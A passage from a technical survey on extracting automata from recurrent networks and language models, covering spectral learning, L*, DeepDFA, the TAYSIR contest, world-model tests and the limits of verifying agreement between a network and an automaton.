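In *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Vahed and Omlin (2004) extracted automata without using hidden states, as they had in a first version in 1999. They recorded the network's output for every string up to a given length and arranged the strings as a tree that branches at each symbol. An algorithm that Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin published in 1973 turns such a tree into a DFA by merging nodes whose outputs agree on every continuation recorded for both. The method's weakness is the size of the tree, which has 2,047 nodes for strings of 0s and 1s up to length 10, but about 300 trillion for a 28-symbol alphabet.

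Vahed and Omlin's method recovered the correct DFA more often than clustering did, according to Jacobsson, who knew of no other experiment that compared extraction methods. The evidence is narrow because the experiment used only one target, a randomly generated DFA with 10 states. Vahed and Omlin attribute the difference to the shortcuts that make cluster analysis computationally feasible, such as limiting the number of clusters or the part of the space that is searched. These shortcuts can make the automaton unfaithful to the network, perhaps even on the training strings.

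Vahed and Omlin's program would return the same DFA for a lookup table that gave the network's answers, so recovering the correct DFA is not by itself evidence about the network's internal states. This holds for every extraction method, including clustering methods that read hidden states, because the network's answers alone could have led to the same minimal DFA.

### Weighted automata from language models

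A DFA cannot match a language model's probabilities directly, so Weiss and colleagues turn them into yes-or-no answers with a threshold t. The converted model accepts a string if each symbol, and then stopping, has a probability of at least t. The researcher chooses t, and the extracted DFA depends on that choice. In the two-state language model introduced earlier, every symbol has a probability of at least 0.3, and the model can stop only in E, with probability 0.2. With t = 0.1, the converted model accepts exactly the even-1s language, but with t = 0.25 it accepts nothing, because the probability of stopping is always below t.

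A weighted automaton can keep the probabilities. One way to extract it, which Ayache and colleagues applied to recurrent networks in 2018, is spectral learning. It starts from a table similar to that of L*, with prefixes as rows and continuations as columns, but each entry is the probability that the model gives to the whole string. For the two-state model, part of the table is:

| Prefix | then nothing | then 1 |
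|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 11 | 0.03 | 0 |

The row for 0 is half the row for the empty string, the row for 11 is 0.15 times the row for the empty string, and the row for 10 is half the row for 1. Two rows are enough to produce all the others, however many prefixes and continuations the table includes, so the table has rank two. The rank is the number of states that the smallest weighted automaton needs.

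The same multiples give the transitions. Let the rows for the empty string and for 1 be the two states. Reading a 1 turns the first row into the second and turns the second into 0.15 times the first. Reading a 0 halves either row. So

A₁ = [0, 1; 0.15, 0] and A₀ = [0.5, 0; 0, 0.5],

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The initial vector α is (1, 0), and the final vector β is the first column of the table for the two chosen rows, (0.2, 0). For the string 101 the product α · A₁ · A₀ · A₁ · β is 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.015, as it should be.

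A trained network's table will not have such exact multiples, so spectral learning uses singular value decomposition to break the table into simple components ordered by size, and keeps only the largest. The researcher chooses how many to keep, which sets the number of states much as k does in clustering.

The extracted weights need not be probabilities of moving between states. The original model writes a 1 with probability 0.3 in E and 0.5 in O, while the corresponding weights in A₁ are 1 and 0.15. Only the product, 0.15, is the same. Marzouk and de la Higuera list this loss of meaning as a drawback of spectral learning, and add that general weighted automata are not suited to generating text. The advantages are that these automata can represent more than other kinds of weighted automaton and that the spectral method handles noise well.

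Spectral learning needs only the probabilities of strings, so it treats the network as a black box. In 2020, Okudono and colleagues introduced a method based on regression that does use hidden states. Like the network, a weighted automaton carries a vector as it reads. In the example, this vector is (0, 1) after the string 1, (0, 0.5) after 10 and (0.15, 0) after 11. They fit a function that predicts the automaton's vector from the network's hidden state after the same string. The function then guides a search for counterexamples, which are strings on which the network and the automaton disagree, and the method uses each one it finds to improve the automaton. Weiss and colleagues also used hidden states to find counterexamples.

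In 2019, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav instead used a version of L* that learns deterministic automata with probabilities. Such an automaton is in one definite state after each string, which makes it easier to read and lets it generate text, but it can represent fewer models. The program has to treat two prefixes as equivalent when their probabilities are close enough, but two prefixes that are each close to a third may not be close to each other. With a tolerance of 0.05, a probability of 0.54 matches both 0.50 and 0.58, but those two don't match each other. Which prefixes share a state can therefore depend on how the program groups them.

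For probabilistic automata, one form of the equivalence question is decidable. Marzouk and de la Higuera report that an algorithm can determine whether a recurrent language model and the automaton assign any string probabilities that differ by more than a fixed amount c, provided that the language model's probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities can differ by that much only if one of them is above c. A program can therefore list strings until each model has less than c of its probability left, and compare the two models only on those strings. However, the list may be very long, and the problem is NP-hard even for strings up to a fixed length, so no efficient algorithm is known.

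## Can the automaton do the task better than the network?

An extracted automaton can do the task better than the network it came from. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) reported an early example in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*. In a companion paper, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, they tried grid quantisation on a language they did not know. A program generated a random 10-state DFA and used it to label strings. They trained four recurrent networks, two with 6 hidden values and two with 10, on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order. Three learned the whole training set.

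The researchers then extracted automata using coarser and finer grids. Two of the networks yielded the same 10-state automaton, while the other automata all differed from one another and usually had more than 100 states. The researchers guessed correctly that the repeated automaton was the original, so it makes no errors on strings of any length. The networks all misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, though usually less than 1% of them. Giles and colleagues describe the network as a tool for finding the automaton, which an engineer can then use without the network.

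Omlin and Giles made the comparison on a larger scale, again with a random 10-state DFA. They trained 25 networks on each of five training sets and extracted automata with every grid from q = 2 to q = 10. They kept only the automata that fitted the training data, meaning that they classified every training string correctly. These are some of the average error rates:

| Training strings | Test strings | Networks | Smallest DFA that fits | Other DFAs that fit |
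|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | up to length 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | length 100 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 | length 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | length 1,000 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 50 | length 1,000 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With 1,000 training strings, the smallest automaton was almost perfect on long strings, while the networks got about one in 22 wrong. With 50 training strings, the automata were still more accurate than the networks, but they got 41% of strings wrong, too many to be useful.

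### Drift

The usual explanation for the gain is that the network's hidden state drifts. According to Das and Mozer in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, each state of the automaton corresponds roughly to a region of hidden states, but the hidden state is continuous and can move from one region into another. This happens mostly on strings longer than those in the training set. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, also attribute poor performance on long strings to unstable internal states.

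In the invented network for the even-1s task, the first coordinate of the hidden state starts at 0.1, and the network rejects when it is above 0.5. Suppose that every 0 raised this coordinate by 0.01. After fifty 0s it would be 0.6, and the network would reject a string that contains no 1s. An automaton extracted with the grid would not make this mistake. The search follows a single 0 from region A, which leaves the hidden state in A, so it records a transition from A to itself. The automaton then stays in A however many 0s follow. Leaving out the network's drift makes the automaton less faithful to the network, but more accurate on this string.

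Even rare errors add up over a long string. If a network has a 0.1% chance of moving to a wrong state at each step, it processes a share of 0.999ⁿ of strings of length n without error. That is 98.5% at length 15, 90.5% at length 100 and only 36.8% at length 1,000, so a test on short strings would hardly reveal the problem. Some strings with errors would still get the right final answer by luck, since in the even-1s task a second error cancels the first. Even so, only about 57% of the answers at length 1,000 would be correct, little better than guessing.

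The networks of Omlin and Giles did not follow this formula. Their error rate rose from 0.84% on short strings to 4.61% at length 100, but it was no higher at length 1,000. If errors had occurred at a constant rate per symbol and never been corrected, the error rate would have risen from 4.6% at length 100 to about 38% at length 1,000. One possible reason is that a network can recover from a wrong state. In the language of strings that never contain three 0s in a row, a network that miscounts the latest run of 0s can return to the right state at the next 1, because the count no longer matters. In the even-1s task, no later symbol can repair an error, so the effect of drift on the error rate depends on the language.

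Not every network drifts. Giles and colleagues mention networks that classified every test string correctly, and the network that Van Rossem and Saxe trained on the even-1s task in 2025 was still correct on strings of length 10,000. An automaton can't be more accurate than such a network at those lengths, although it may take less computation to run.

The last column of the table gives another reason to doubt that drift explains the whole gain. None of these automata can drift, since a DFA follows its transitions exactly. Yet at length 1,000 the larger ones were wrong about as often as the networks. Some of their transitions must have been wrong, and a long string is more likely to use one of them. Only the smallest automaton that fitted the data was nearly free of errors. Almost all of the improvement at this length therefore came from choosing the right automaton, not merely from replacing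 the network with one.

### Learning an automaton directly from the data

In both experiments, a 10-state DFA supplied the correct answers. A method that returns only small DFAs therefore searches a restricted set that includes the right answer, while network training is not restricted in this way. This restriction alone might explain the gain. A researcher can test this by giving the same training strings to a program that learns automata directly. If its automaton is as good as the extracted one, the network contributed nothing to the result. Omlin and Giles compared their automata only with the networks, although they acknowledged that recurrent networks might not be the best tools for learning regular languages.

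One direct method looks for the smallest DFA that fits all the training strings. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, can still handle many cases. The values determine the DFA's transitions and accepting states, and the conditions require it to classify every training string correctly. The researcher raises the number of states until the solver finds a solution.

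*DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) compares such a solver with two methods that use networks. One is the L* extraction of Weiss and colleagues, applied to the best of several LSTMs and GRUs. The other is the paper's own method, also called DeepDFA, a recurrent network that turns into an automaton during training. Its hidden state is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state of the automaton. Each symbol has a matrix, in which each row gives the probabilities of moving from one state to each state. The network reads a symbol by multiplying the list by that symbol's matrix.

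Each probability in a row is proportional to exp(score/τ), where the score is trained and τ is the temperature. With scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1, and 0.9997 and 0.0003 at a temperature of 0.25. As the temperature falls, each row approaches a single 1 among 0s, which is a transition of a DFA. During training, the temperature starts at 1 and falls by 0.1% after each pass through the data. At the end, the researchers read the DFA from the matrices and minimise it.

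On the seven Tomita grammars, the solver and DeepDFA both found automata of the right size that classified all the test strings correctly. L* extraction did the same on six. On the remaining one, where a string is in the language if its numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of three, its automata had 171 states on average instead of three. The researchers also tried larger random DFAs, five for each setting, with test strings about three times as long as the longest training strings. The table gives the average accuracy for most of these settings, with the average number of states in brackets:

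| Target DFA | SAT solver | L* extraction | DeepDFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 states, 2 symbols | 100% (8) | 99.9% (16) | 100% (8) |
| 10 states, 3 symbols | 100% (10) | 97.4% (296) | 100% (11) |
| 20 states, 3 symbols | 100% (18) | 69.5% (390) | 99.9% (19) |
| 30 states, 2 symbols | out of memory | 99.9% (77) | 100% (23) |
| 30 states, 3 symbols | out of memory | 61.7% (373) | 100% (28) |

The solver was perfect whenever it finished. The comparison favored the other two methods, because their averages include only the best five of ten runs. For a target with 10 states, like those in the 1990s experiments, the solver took at most about two minutes on a laptop processor. So when the language is regular, the automaton is small and the labels are correct, an engineer doesn't need to train a network first.

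The solver failed on the 30-state targets and also when the data contained mistakes. After Umili and Capobianco flipped 1% of the training labels, it ran out of memory on all the random DFAs and on five of the seven Tomita grammars. It has to fit every label, including the wrong ones, so even the smallest DFA that fits may be very large. DeepDFA's accuracy on the random DFAs, averaged over all ten runs, was still between 94% and 99.6%. L* extraction reached 98% or more on the targets with two symbols, but only 60% and 66% on the two largest targets with three symbols.

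Training a network can therefore help with noisy data and with targets too large for the solver. But the more reliable of the two network methods was DeepDFA, which is restricted to automata by design. The comparison does not include a greedy direct method, such as one that merges states step by step, which might cope with larger targets. It also does not list the accuracies of the LSTMs and GRUs beside those of the automata, so L* extraction may have failed because the networks had not learned the language. The hundreds of states in the extracted automata suggest this, since Weiss and colleagues also got very large automata from networks that had learned their task badly.

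### Networks trained to have discrete states

DeepDFA belongs to a line of work that makes a network's states discrete during training instead of dividing them up afterwards. In 1994, Das and Mozer built a network called DOLCE on the assumption that every hidden state is one of finitely many true states plus some noise. After each symbol, DOLCE estimates how probable each true state is and replaces the hidden state with an average of the true states, weighted by these probabilities. As errors on the training strings become rarer, the assumed noise shrinks, until a single true state has nearly all the weight. Training also penalises using many states.

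Das and Mozer tested DOLCE on the seven Tomita grammars, with ten trained networks for each and 3,000 new strings. It made fewer errors than an ordinary recurrent network or a network whose hidden states they clustered only after training. They had expected this because ordinary training takes no account of later clustering, so the hidden states may not fall into natural clusters. As a result, hidden states that correspond to the same state of the automaton may end up in different clusters. The same problem affects anyone who clusters hidden states to explain a network.

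Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022) used a similar design in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*. Their networks replace every hidden state with a weighted average of a fixed number of trained vectors, called centroids. This average can still take infinitely many values, but the researchers proved that the network becomes equivalent to a DFA as the temperature that controls the weights approaches zero, provided that the network has no other memory. GRUs meet this condition. On the five Tomita grammars that an ordinary GRU could learn within an hour, they recovered the correct minimal DFA every time, although the network had 50 centroids.

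An LSTM doesn't meet the condition, because it has a second memory, the cell state, whose values have no upper limit. Wang and colleagues trained LSTMs on balanced brackets mixed with letters, nested at most five deep, and tested them on brackets nested 20 deep in strings of up to 1,000 symbols. An ordinary LSTM was wrong on 54% of these strings. An LSTM with centroids, and with extra connections that let its gates use the cell state, was wrong on 38% after training on about 1,000 strings and on 2% after training on about 22,000. It mostly used two centroids, one for accepting and one for rejecting, and used its cell state to count the open brackets. A two-state automaton read from the centroids would leave out the count, which is the only difficult part of the task.

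Without the extra connections, an LSTM with centroids did no better than an ordinary one on the deepest brackets. On palindromes of up to 100 letters, the ordinary LSTM had an error rate of 31%. Adding either the centroids or the extra connections reduced it to 28%, and adding both reduced it to 10.5%.

Discrete states can also reduce accuracy when the task has no known automaton. Wang and colleagues trained LSTMs to judge whether film reviews were positive and to recognise handwritten digits from a sequence of pixels. They also tried two stricter versions, which come closer to choosing a single centroid at each step. Except for the ordinary LSTM, all the networks below have the extra connections:

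| Network | Error on reviews | Error on digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 10.1% | 2.3% |
| Weighted average of centroids | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Stricter versions | 11.0% and 11.1% | 4.1% and 6.7% |

The weighted average did better than the ordinary LSTM, but the versions most like a finite automaton did worse than the ordinary LSTM on both tasks. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin et al., 2023) proposes a related change for transformers, retraining the network so that each layer's activations are sums of a few vectors from a fixed, learned list.

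All these methods change the model. An automaton extracted from a network modified in this way can describe it well, because training has pushed the network towards having states like an automaton's. But the automaton is weak evidence about how an ordinary network trained on the same strings works, since that network may do the task differently.

### The TAYSIR competition

*TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest held in spring 2023 to replace trained networks with simpler models. The contest's full name includes the phrase "simple and interpretable representations". The organisers trained more than 10,000 networks and chose 21. Eleven were yes-or-no classifiers, for tasks such as deciding whether a string belonged to an artificial language or whether a protein was an enzyme. The other ten were language models, trained on strings generated by random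 automata and hidden Markov models or taken from natural language, biology and software engineering. Most of the 21 were recurrent networks, but each group included one transformer.

Entrants received the networks and some data, and could submit any kind of model, not just automata. More than 40 teams registered, and seven of them submitted over 700 models between them. The organisers scored each model with a formula in which lower is better:

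score = ½ · C · error + ¼ · (model's memory ÷ network's memory) + ¼ · (model's time ÷ network's time)

The error measures disagreement with the network's outputs, even on tasks where the organisers knew the right answers. C is 1 for the yes-or-no tasks. For the language models, C scales up errors that would otherwise be too small to matter.

Half of the score was for fidelity and half for low use of computing resources, with nothing for interpretability, so a model that nobody could read might have won. Eyraud and colleagues argue that a model that produces similar outputs with fewer resources is useful even if people can't fully understand it. That is a reasonable argument for replacing the network, but not for claiming to explain it. When they published the results, they did not yet know what methods the entrants had used.

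The score also did not reward correct answers. In one of the enzyme tasks, the network classified only 60% of the test proteins correctly, and the winning model agreed with it on 99.2%. A model that classified every protein correctly would have agreed with the network on about 60% and scored far below the winner.

On six of the yes-or-no tasks, the best models had almost no errors, so memory use decided the ranking. But the organisers found that even an empty model that always gave the same answer used about 120 megabytes, because of the software that ran it. Memory use also varied with library versions. The organisers acknowledge that this made the measure less informative.

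The published results suggest that a model could do well while ignoring its input. On one task based on a context-free language, the organisers' own baseline disagreed with the network on 92.7416% of the strings and one entry disagreed on 7.2584%. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model accepted every string and the other rejected every string. That entry came second with a score of 0.103, against the winner's 0.092, although the winner disagreed with the network on only 0.7% of the strings. On the other enzyme task, the baseline and two entries had exactly the same error, 32.7%, and one of these entries won.

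Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig won overall with *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, scoring best on four of the eleven yes-or-no tasks and nine of the ten language models. They learned how each network behaved by testing it as a black box. They call the extracted models interpretable, although such models support only claims about how the networks behave.

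### Programs and hidden Markov models

A computer program can also replace the network. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud and colleagues (2024) turned recurrent networks trained on small algorithmic tasks into programs. Their method simplifies the network's hidden states into discrete values, then looks for short formulas that reproduce how those values change from step to step. Because a program can store a whole number of any size, it can count open brackets at any depth, which no finite automaton can do.

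Ctrl-G, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the network. It makes a language model's output meet a formal constraint, such as containing certain words. A researcher writes the constraint as a DFA and trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. Together, the DFA and the hidden Markov model can be used to compute efficiently how likely a half-written text is to meet the constraint once finished. Computing this from the language model itself would be impractical because there are too many possible continuations.

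At each step, Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability for each possible next word by the hidden Markov model's estimate of the chance that the finished text will meet the constraint if that word is chosen. Suppose the language model gives word A a probability of 0.6 and word B a probability of 0.4, and the estimates are 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. The products are 0.06 and 0.20, so after rescaling, B has a probability of 77%. If a word would make the constraint impossible to meet, its estimate is zero and the language model can't generate it. The hidden Markov model would generate much worse text than the language model on its own, but here it only has to estimate these chances well enough to guide the language model's choice of words.

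## What can the automaton show about the language a network has learned?

An extracted automaton can reveal mistakes that an ordinary test set misses. Weiss and colleagues showed this with two recurrent networks that had learned their training strings perfectly, one trained on email addresses and the other on balanced brackets.

The email network was an LSTM. It had to accept strings made up of a name, an @, a domain name and an ending such as .com, .net or .co.uk, in an alphabet of 38 symbols. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. During extraction with L*, the search for counterexamples soon found three strings that the network accepted, although none of them contains an @:

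| String | Search time |
|---|---|
| 25.net | 1.6 s |
| 5x.nem | 2.3 s |

| 2hs.net | 3.6 s |

The extraction itself failed. L* proposed an automaton with 134 states after 178 seconds and was still refining it when the 400-second limit ran out. This automaton did little better than chance on the training strings, so it was useless as a description of the network, but the search had already exposed the errors. Random testing, also given 400 seconds, found no counterexample except the valid address the researchers had supplied at the start.

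Weiss and colleagues trained the bracket network, a GRU, on about 44,600 strings with brackets nested up to 11 deep, and it classified at least 99.9% of the test strings correctly. Over the first eight counterexamples, L* proposed automata that accepted balanced strings up to increasing depths. The ninth counterexample, which took 10.7 seconds to find, was a string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted. The final automaton no longer matched balanced strings up to any depth. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to peculiarities of its training strings. They report finding simple misclassified strings for many other networks with perfect scores on large test sets.

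### Why extra states mean errors

L* adds a state only when the network's answers distinguish two prefixes. Suppose a network has learned the even-1s task and L* extracts three states from it. A different prefix leads to each state, and since there are only two parities, at least two of the three prefixes must have the same parity. Say these are 11 and 0000. Since they lead to different states, adding some continuation to both, such as 01, gives one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects. But 1101 and 000001 both have an odd number of 1s, so the network must be wrong about one of them.

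The same argument works for any regular language. If L* returns an automaton with more states than the smallest DFA for the task, the network has misclassified at least one string in L*'s table. The researcher can find it by comparing the answers in the table with the correct ones.

The number of extra states doesn't measure how common the errors are. If a network gets only one string wrong, and that string has 20 symbols, the automaton that matches the network needs 23 states: E, O and one for each of the string's 21 prefixes, including the empty string and the string itself. An automaton with the right number of states can also have the wrong language. The faulty automaton that k-means produced for the invented network had two states, like the correct one.

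The argument also depends on using L*, because L* derives every state from the network's answers. With a grid or clustering, extra states may only mean that the regions were badly chosen. No finite number of states is correct for balanced brackets, so the researcher has to examine which strings the automaton accepts instead of counting its states.

### Treating a language model as a recogniser

Weiss and colleagues treat a language model as a recogniser by applying their threshold t to the probability of each symbol, which allows them to accept strings of any length. A threshold on the probability of the whole string would be of little use because the probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so at most 1/t strings could reach it, or 100 strings for t = 0.01.

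One advantage of this approach is that the network can learn from correct strings alone. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU language model on 50,000 such strings, containing three kinds of brackets and the letters a, b and c, then extracted automata with t = 0.01. After 128 seconds L* proposed an automaton with 26 states that accepted many correct nestings up to three deep. The next proposal had 47 states and accepted [([a]]), which closes its brackets in the wrong order. The network accepted this string too, so the automaton had revealed an error in the network. The automaton also seems to show that the network first goes wrong at the letter a, which should leave the state unchanged but leads to a different one.

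The automaton can make errors that the network does not. In another run, Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples by generating strings of up to ten symbols from the language model. The final automaton accepted `]]]}`, but the network rejected that string, so further counterexamples would have corrected the automaton.

Reducing each probability to a yes or a no loses two kinds of information. First, all differences above the threshold disappear. In the two-state language model introduced earlier, state E writes a 0 with probability 0.5 and a 1 with probability 0.3. If these became 0.2 and 0.6, the model would write a 1 twice as often from E, but the DFA extracted with t = 0.1 would stay the same. Two states that allow the same symbols with different probabilities can even merge into one.

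Second, the threshold hides low-probability symbols, even when their probabilities add up to a lot. Suppose a language model gives each of 25 illegal symbols a probability of 0.009. With t = 0.01 the recogniser rejects them all, yet the model writes an illegal symbol 22.5% of the time. The DFA can therefore show which strings clear the threshold, but not how often the model makes mistakes.

### Testing equivalent pasts without extracting an automaton

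If researchers already know the correct DFA, they can test whether a language model treats equivalent pasts alike without extracting an automaton. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose two such tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The tests also use a threshold on each symbol's probability, usually 0.01. In their DFAs, a string is valid if each symbol is legal where it appears. The even-1s language fits this scheme if # marks the end of a string. The symbols 0 and 1 are always legal, while # is legal only after an even number of 1s.

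A common test checks whether the model's most probable next symbol is legal. On the even-1s language, a model that always ranks 0 first would get a perfect score without tracking parity. Vafa and colleagues give a similar example, a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. On a board 1,000 rows high, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it has no information about the board. They prove that a model that is right about every next symbol after every prefix has recovered the DFA, but a model can be right almost everywhere and still be far from recovering it.

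The **compression test** takes two equivalent pasts and samples continuations that the model accepts after the first. The pair scores 0 if the model rejects any of these continuations after the second, and 1 otherwise.

The **distinction test** takes two pasts that are not equivalent and finds the continuations that are legal after the first but not after the second, keeping only those whose shorter beginnings are legal after both. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first past and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that really do separate the two pasts.

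Suppose a faulty model allows # whenever the last symbol was not a 1. The pasts 0 and 11 are equivalent, since both have an even number of 1s, but the model allows # after 0 and not after 11. It fails the compression test on this pair. For the distinction test, take the pasts 0 and 1. There are four separating continuations of up to three symbols, all legal after 0 and illegal after 1:

| Continuation | Model after 0 | Model after 1 | Separated? |
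|---|---|---|---|
| # | accepts | rejects | yes |
| 0# | accepts | accepts | no |
| 00# | accepts | accepts | no |
| 11# | rejects | rejects | no |

Recall is 25%. Precision is 100%, because # is the only continuation the model uses to tell the two pasts apart, and it is correct.

Both tests look only at outputs, so they support only behavioural claims.

### Taxi routes, Othello and seating puzzles

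Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. The street map had 4,580 intersections. Each state of the correct DFA pairs a current intersection with a destination, which gives about 21 million states. One transformer learned from shortest paths, one from shortest paths on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and one from random walks. The location probe in the table predicts the current intersection from the transformer's activations.

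| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

An untrained transformer scored 3% and 10% on the first two measures and zero on the rest. The three trained transformers produced valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time, and 97% of the first one's routes were the shortest possible. Yet all three often treated equivalent pasts differently.

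The first two transformers may have scored low partly because they had learned which turns are efficient instead of which are legal. The researchers made the test prefixes from random walks, which look unlike shortest paths, and a model of shortest paths is unlikely to give a legal but roundabout turn a probability above 0.01. This explanation doesn't apply to the transformer trained on random walks, so its compression score of 50% is more convincing evidence. Its score was 100% when the researchers tried only continuations of one symbol, so its errors appeared only further along the route.

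Vafa and colleagues tested whether the errors were occasional slips by reconstructing a street map from 6,400 routes that this transformer generated. The map contained streets running in impossible directions. They then added random errors to correct routes at the transformer's error rate, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

The failures also had practical consequences. In one experiment, the researchers replaced some of each transformer's chosen turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from the shortest-path transformer from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. The transformer trained on random walks still produced 93% valid routes when half of the turns were replaced. These results don't depend on a probability threshold, because the researchers counted only whether the finished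 route was valid.

The same tests distinguished two transformers that predicted moves in the board game Othello, though the older tests had shown little difference between them. The one trained on synthetic games scored 98% for compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0%. When 1% of moves were replaced with random legal ones, the championship model completed 66% of games without an illegal move, compared with 99% for the model trained on synthetic games.

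Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models, all from 2024 or earlier, on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information for a full answer, but its compression score was 21%. Compression scores ranged from 8% for Llama 2 to 53% for the largest Qwen 1.5 model, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 40%.

These scores are harder to interpret, because a single inconsistency fails a pair. The researchers gave each model two descriptions of the same situation and asked about up to five further statements. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Its two answers about a statement then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and its answers agree on all five statements with probability 0.82⁵, or about 37%. A low score can therefore come from scattered mistakes as well as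 from a failure to recognise that the two descriptions are of the same situation.

### Verification and the choice of test strings

Verifying a network through an automaton requires some assurance that the two agree. Mayr and Yovine's random testing gives a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The researcher chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement ε, a tolerated chance of failure δ and a distribution from which to draw test strings. With probability at least 1 − δ, an automaton that passes the test disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of strings from that distribution.

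If the true rate of disagreement is above ε, the chance that n random strings all miss it is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). To keep this below δ, the researcher needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) ÷ ε.

For ε = 0.1% and δ = 1%, this is 4.605 ÷ 0.001, or 4,606 strings. L* may propose many automata, and each test is another chance to accept a bad one. A standard remedy is to limit the i-th test's chance of failure to δ/2ⁱ, so that the chances add up to no more than δ. The tenth test then needs 11,537 strings. The size of the network doesn't affect these numbers.

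Suppose the automaton passes, and an exhaustive search shows that it accepts no forbidden string. The automaton and the network then disagree on every forbidden string the network accepts, so such strings make up at most 0.1% of the distribution, with 99% confidence. But the researcher could have concluded the same without an automaton, by running the network on 4,606 random strings and finding that it accepted no forbidden ones.

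The automaton is more useful when the search finds a forbidden string, because the researcher can then test that string on the network. If the network rejects it, L* can use the string as a counterexample to improve the automaton before the next search.

A poor choice of distribution can make the guarantee useless even when it is correct. In the email task, the shortest valid addresses have seven symbols, as in a@b.com. If each symbol is random, only about one string of that length in 61 million is a valid address. An automaton that rejects every string would almost certainly pass a test on random strings against a network that had learned the task perfectly. Weiss and colleagues got an automaton that rejects every string when they applied k-means to their email network.

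A researcher can instead draw test strings from the addresses people actually type, including typos. The guarantee then covers typical use, but it no longer holds if usage changes, and it gives no protection against someone who looks for strings that the network misclassifies.

### Why exact agreement is hard to prove

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* notes that a program can check in polynomial time whether two DFAs accept the same language. But *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* proves that no algorithm can, in general, make this comparison between an automaton and a recurrent network. The proof takes an arbitrary computer program and constructs a ReLU language model with a single symbol, a, whose hidden state carries out the program step by step as the model reads. While the program runs, the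 model gives probability ½ to another a and ½ to ending the string. If the program ever halts, these probabilities change.

A one-state automaton that always gives ½ to each is therefore equivalent to the network exactly when the program never halts. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so none can decide equivalence in every case. No algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata in general either, because a distance of zero would mean they were equivalent.

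The same paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for ReLU language models in general, whether the network gives at least one string accepted by a given DFA a probability above some fixed level. A safety check would need to decide this if the DFA described the forbidden strings.

The 2020 paper states the equivalence result for ReLU language models, including those whose probabilities don't add up to 1. In their 2021 slides, Marzouk and de la Higuera state that it still holds when restricted to models whose probabilities add up to 1. For these models, the comparison with a fixed tolerance c, described earlier, is still decidable, but it establishes only weak agreement because it ignores every string that both models give a probability below c. If c is 0.001, that includes almost every string in a model of ordinary text.

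Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has only finitely many hidden states, and in principle a program could check them all. But a GRU with 50 hidden values of 32 bits each has up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, a number with 482 digits. Limiting the length of the strings doesn't make the problem easy either, because the comparison with tolerance c is then NP-hard even for a network that needs only two bits per number and makes the same prediction at every step. In that proof, the difficulty comes from the automaton, which may have many possible runs on the same string.

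These results concern algorithms that must work for every network, so they don't rule out a proof for a particular one. Wang and colleagues, for example, proved that their networks with centroids become equivalent to DFAs as the temperature approaches zero. Without such a proof, a reported fidelity of 100% means the researchers found no disagreement on the strings they tested. If the network is treated as a black box, no finite number of test strings can establish that it and the automaton agree on every string, though a single string can disprove it.

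## Does the automaton describe a recurrent network's own states or the researcher's choices?

An automaton can agree with a network on every string and still have states that match nothing inside the network. Researchers always make choices when they extract an automaton, and each choice can shape its states. The automaton supports a claim about the network's own states only if its states come from the network rather than from those choices.

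### What the researcher supplies

A researcher may supply any of the following:

- The class of machine. A program that returns DFAs will return one even from a network that counts open brackets without limit. From one language model, a researcher can get a DFA by applying a threshold or a weighted automaton by keeping the probabilities.
- The number of regions. With two clusters, k-means divided the invented network's hidden states by the last symbol. With four, it separated them by parity as well.
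- The choice of one automaton among several. For k-means, Weiss and colleagues kept the automaton that agreed best with each network. This selects for matching answers, so the chosen automaton may not have the states most like the network's.
- Minimisation. In the invented network, it removed the memory of the last symbol.
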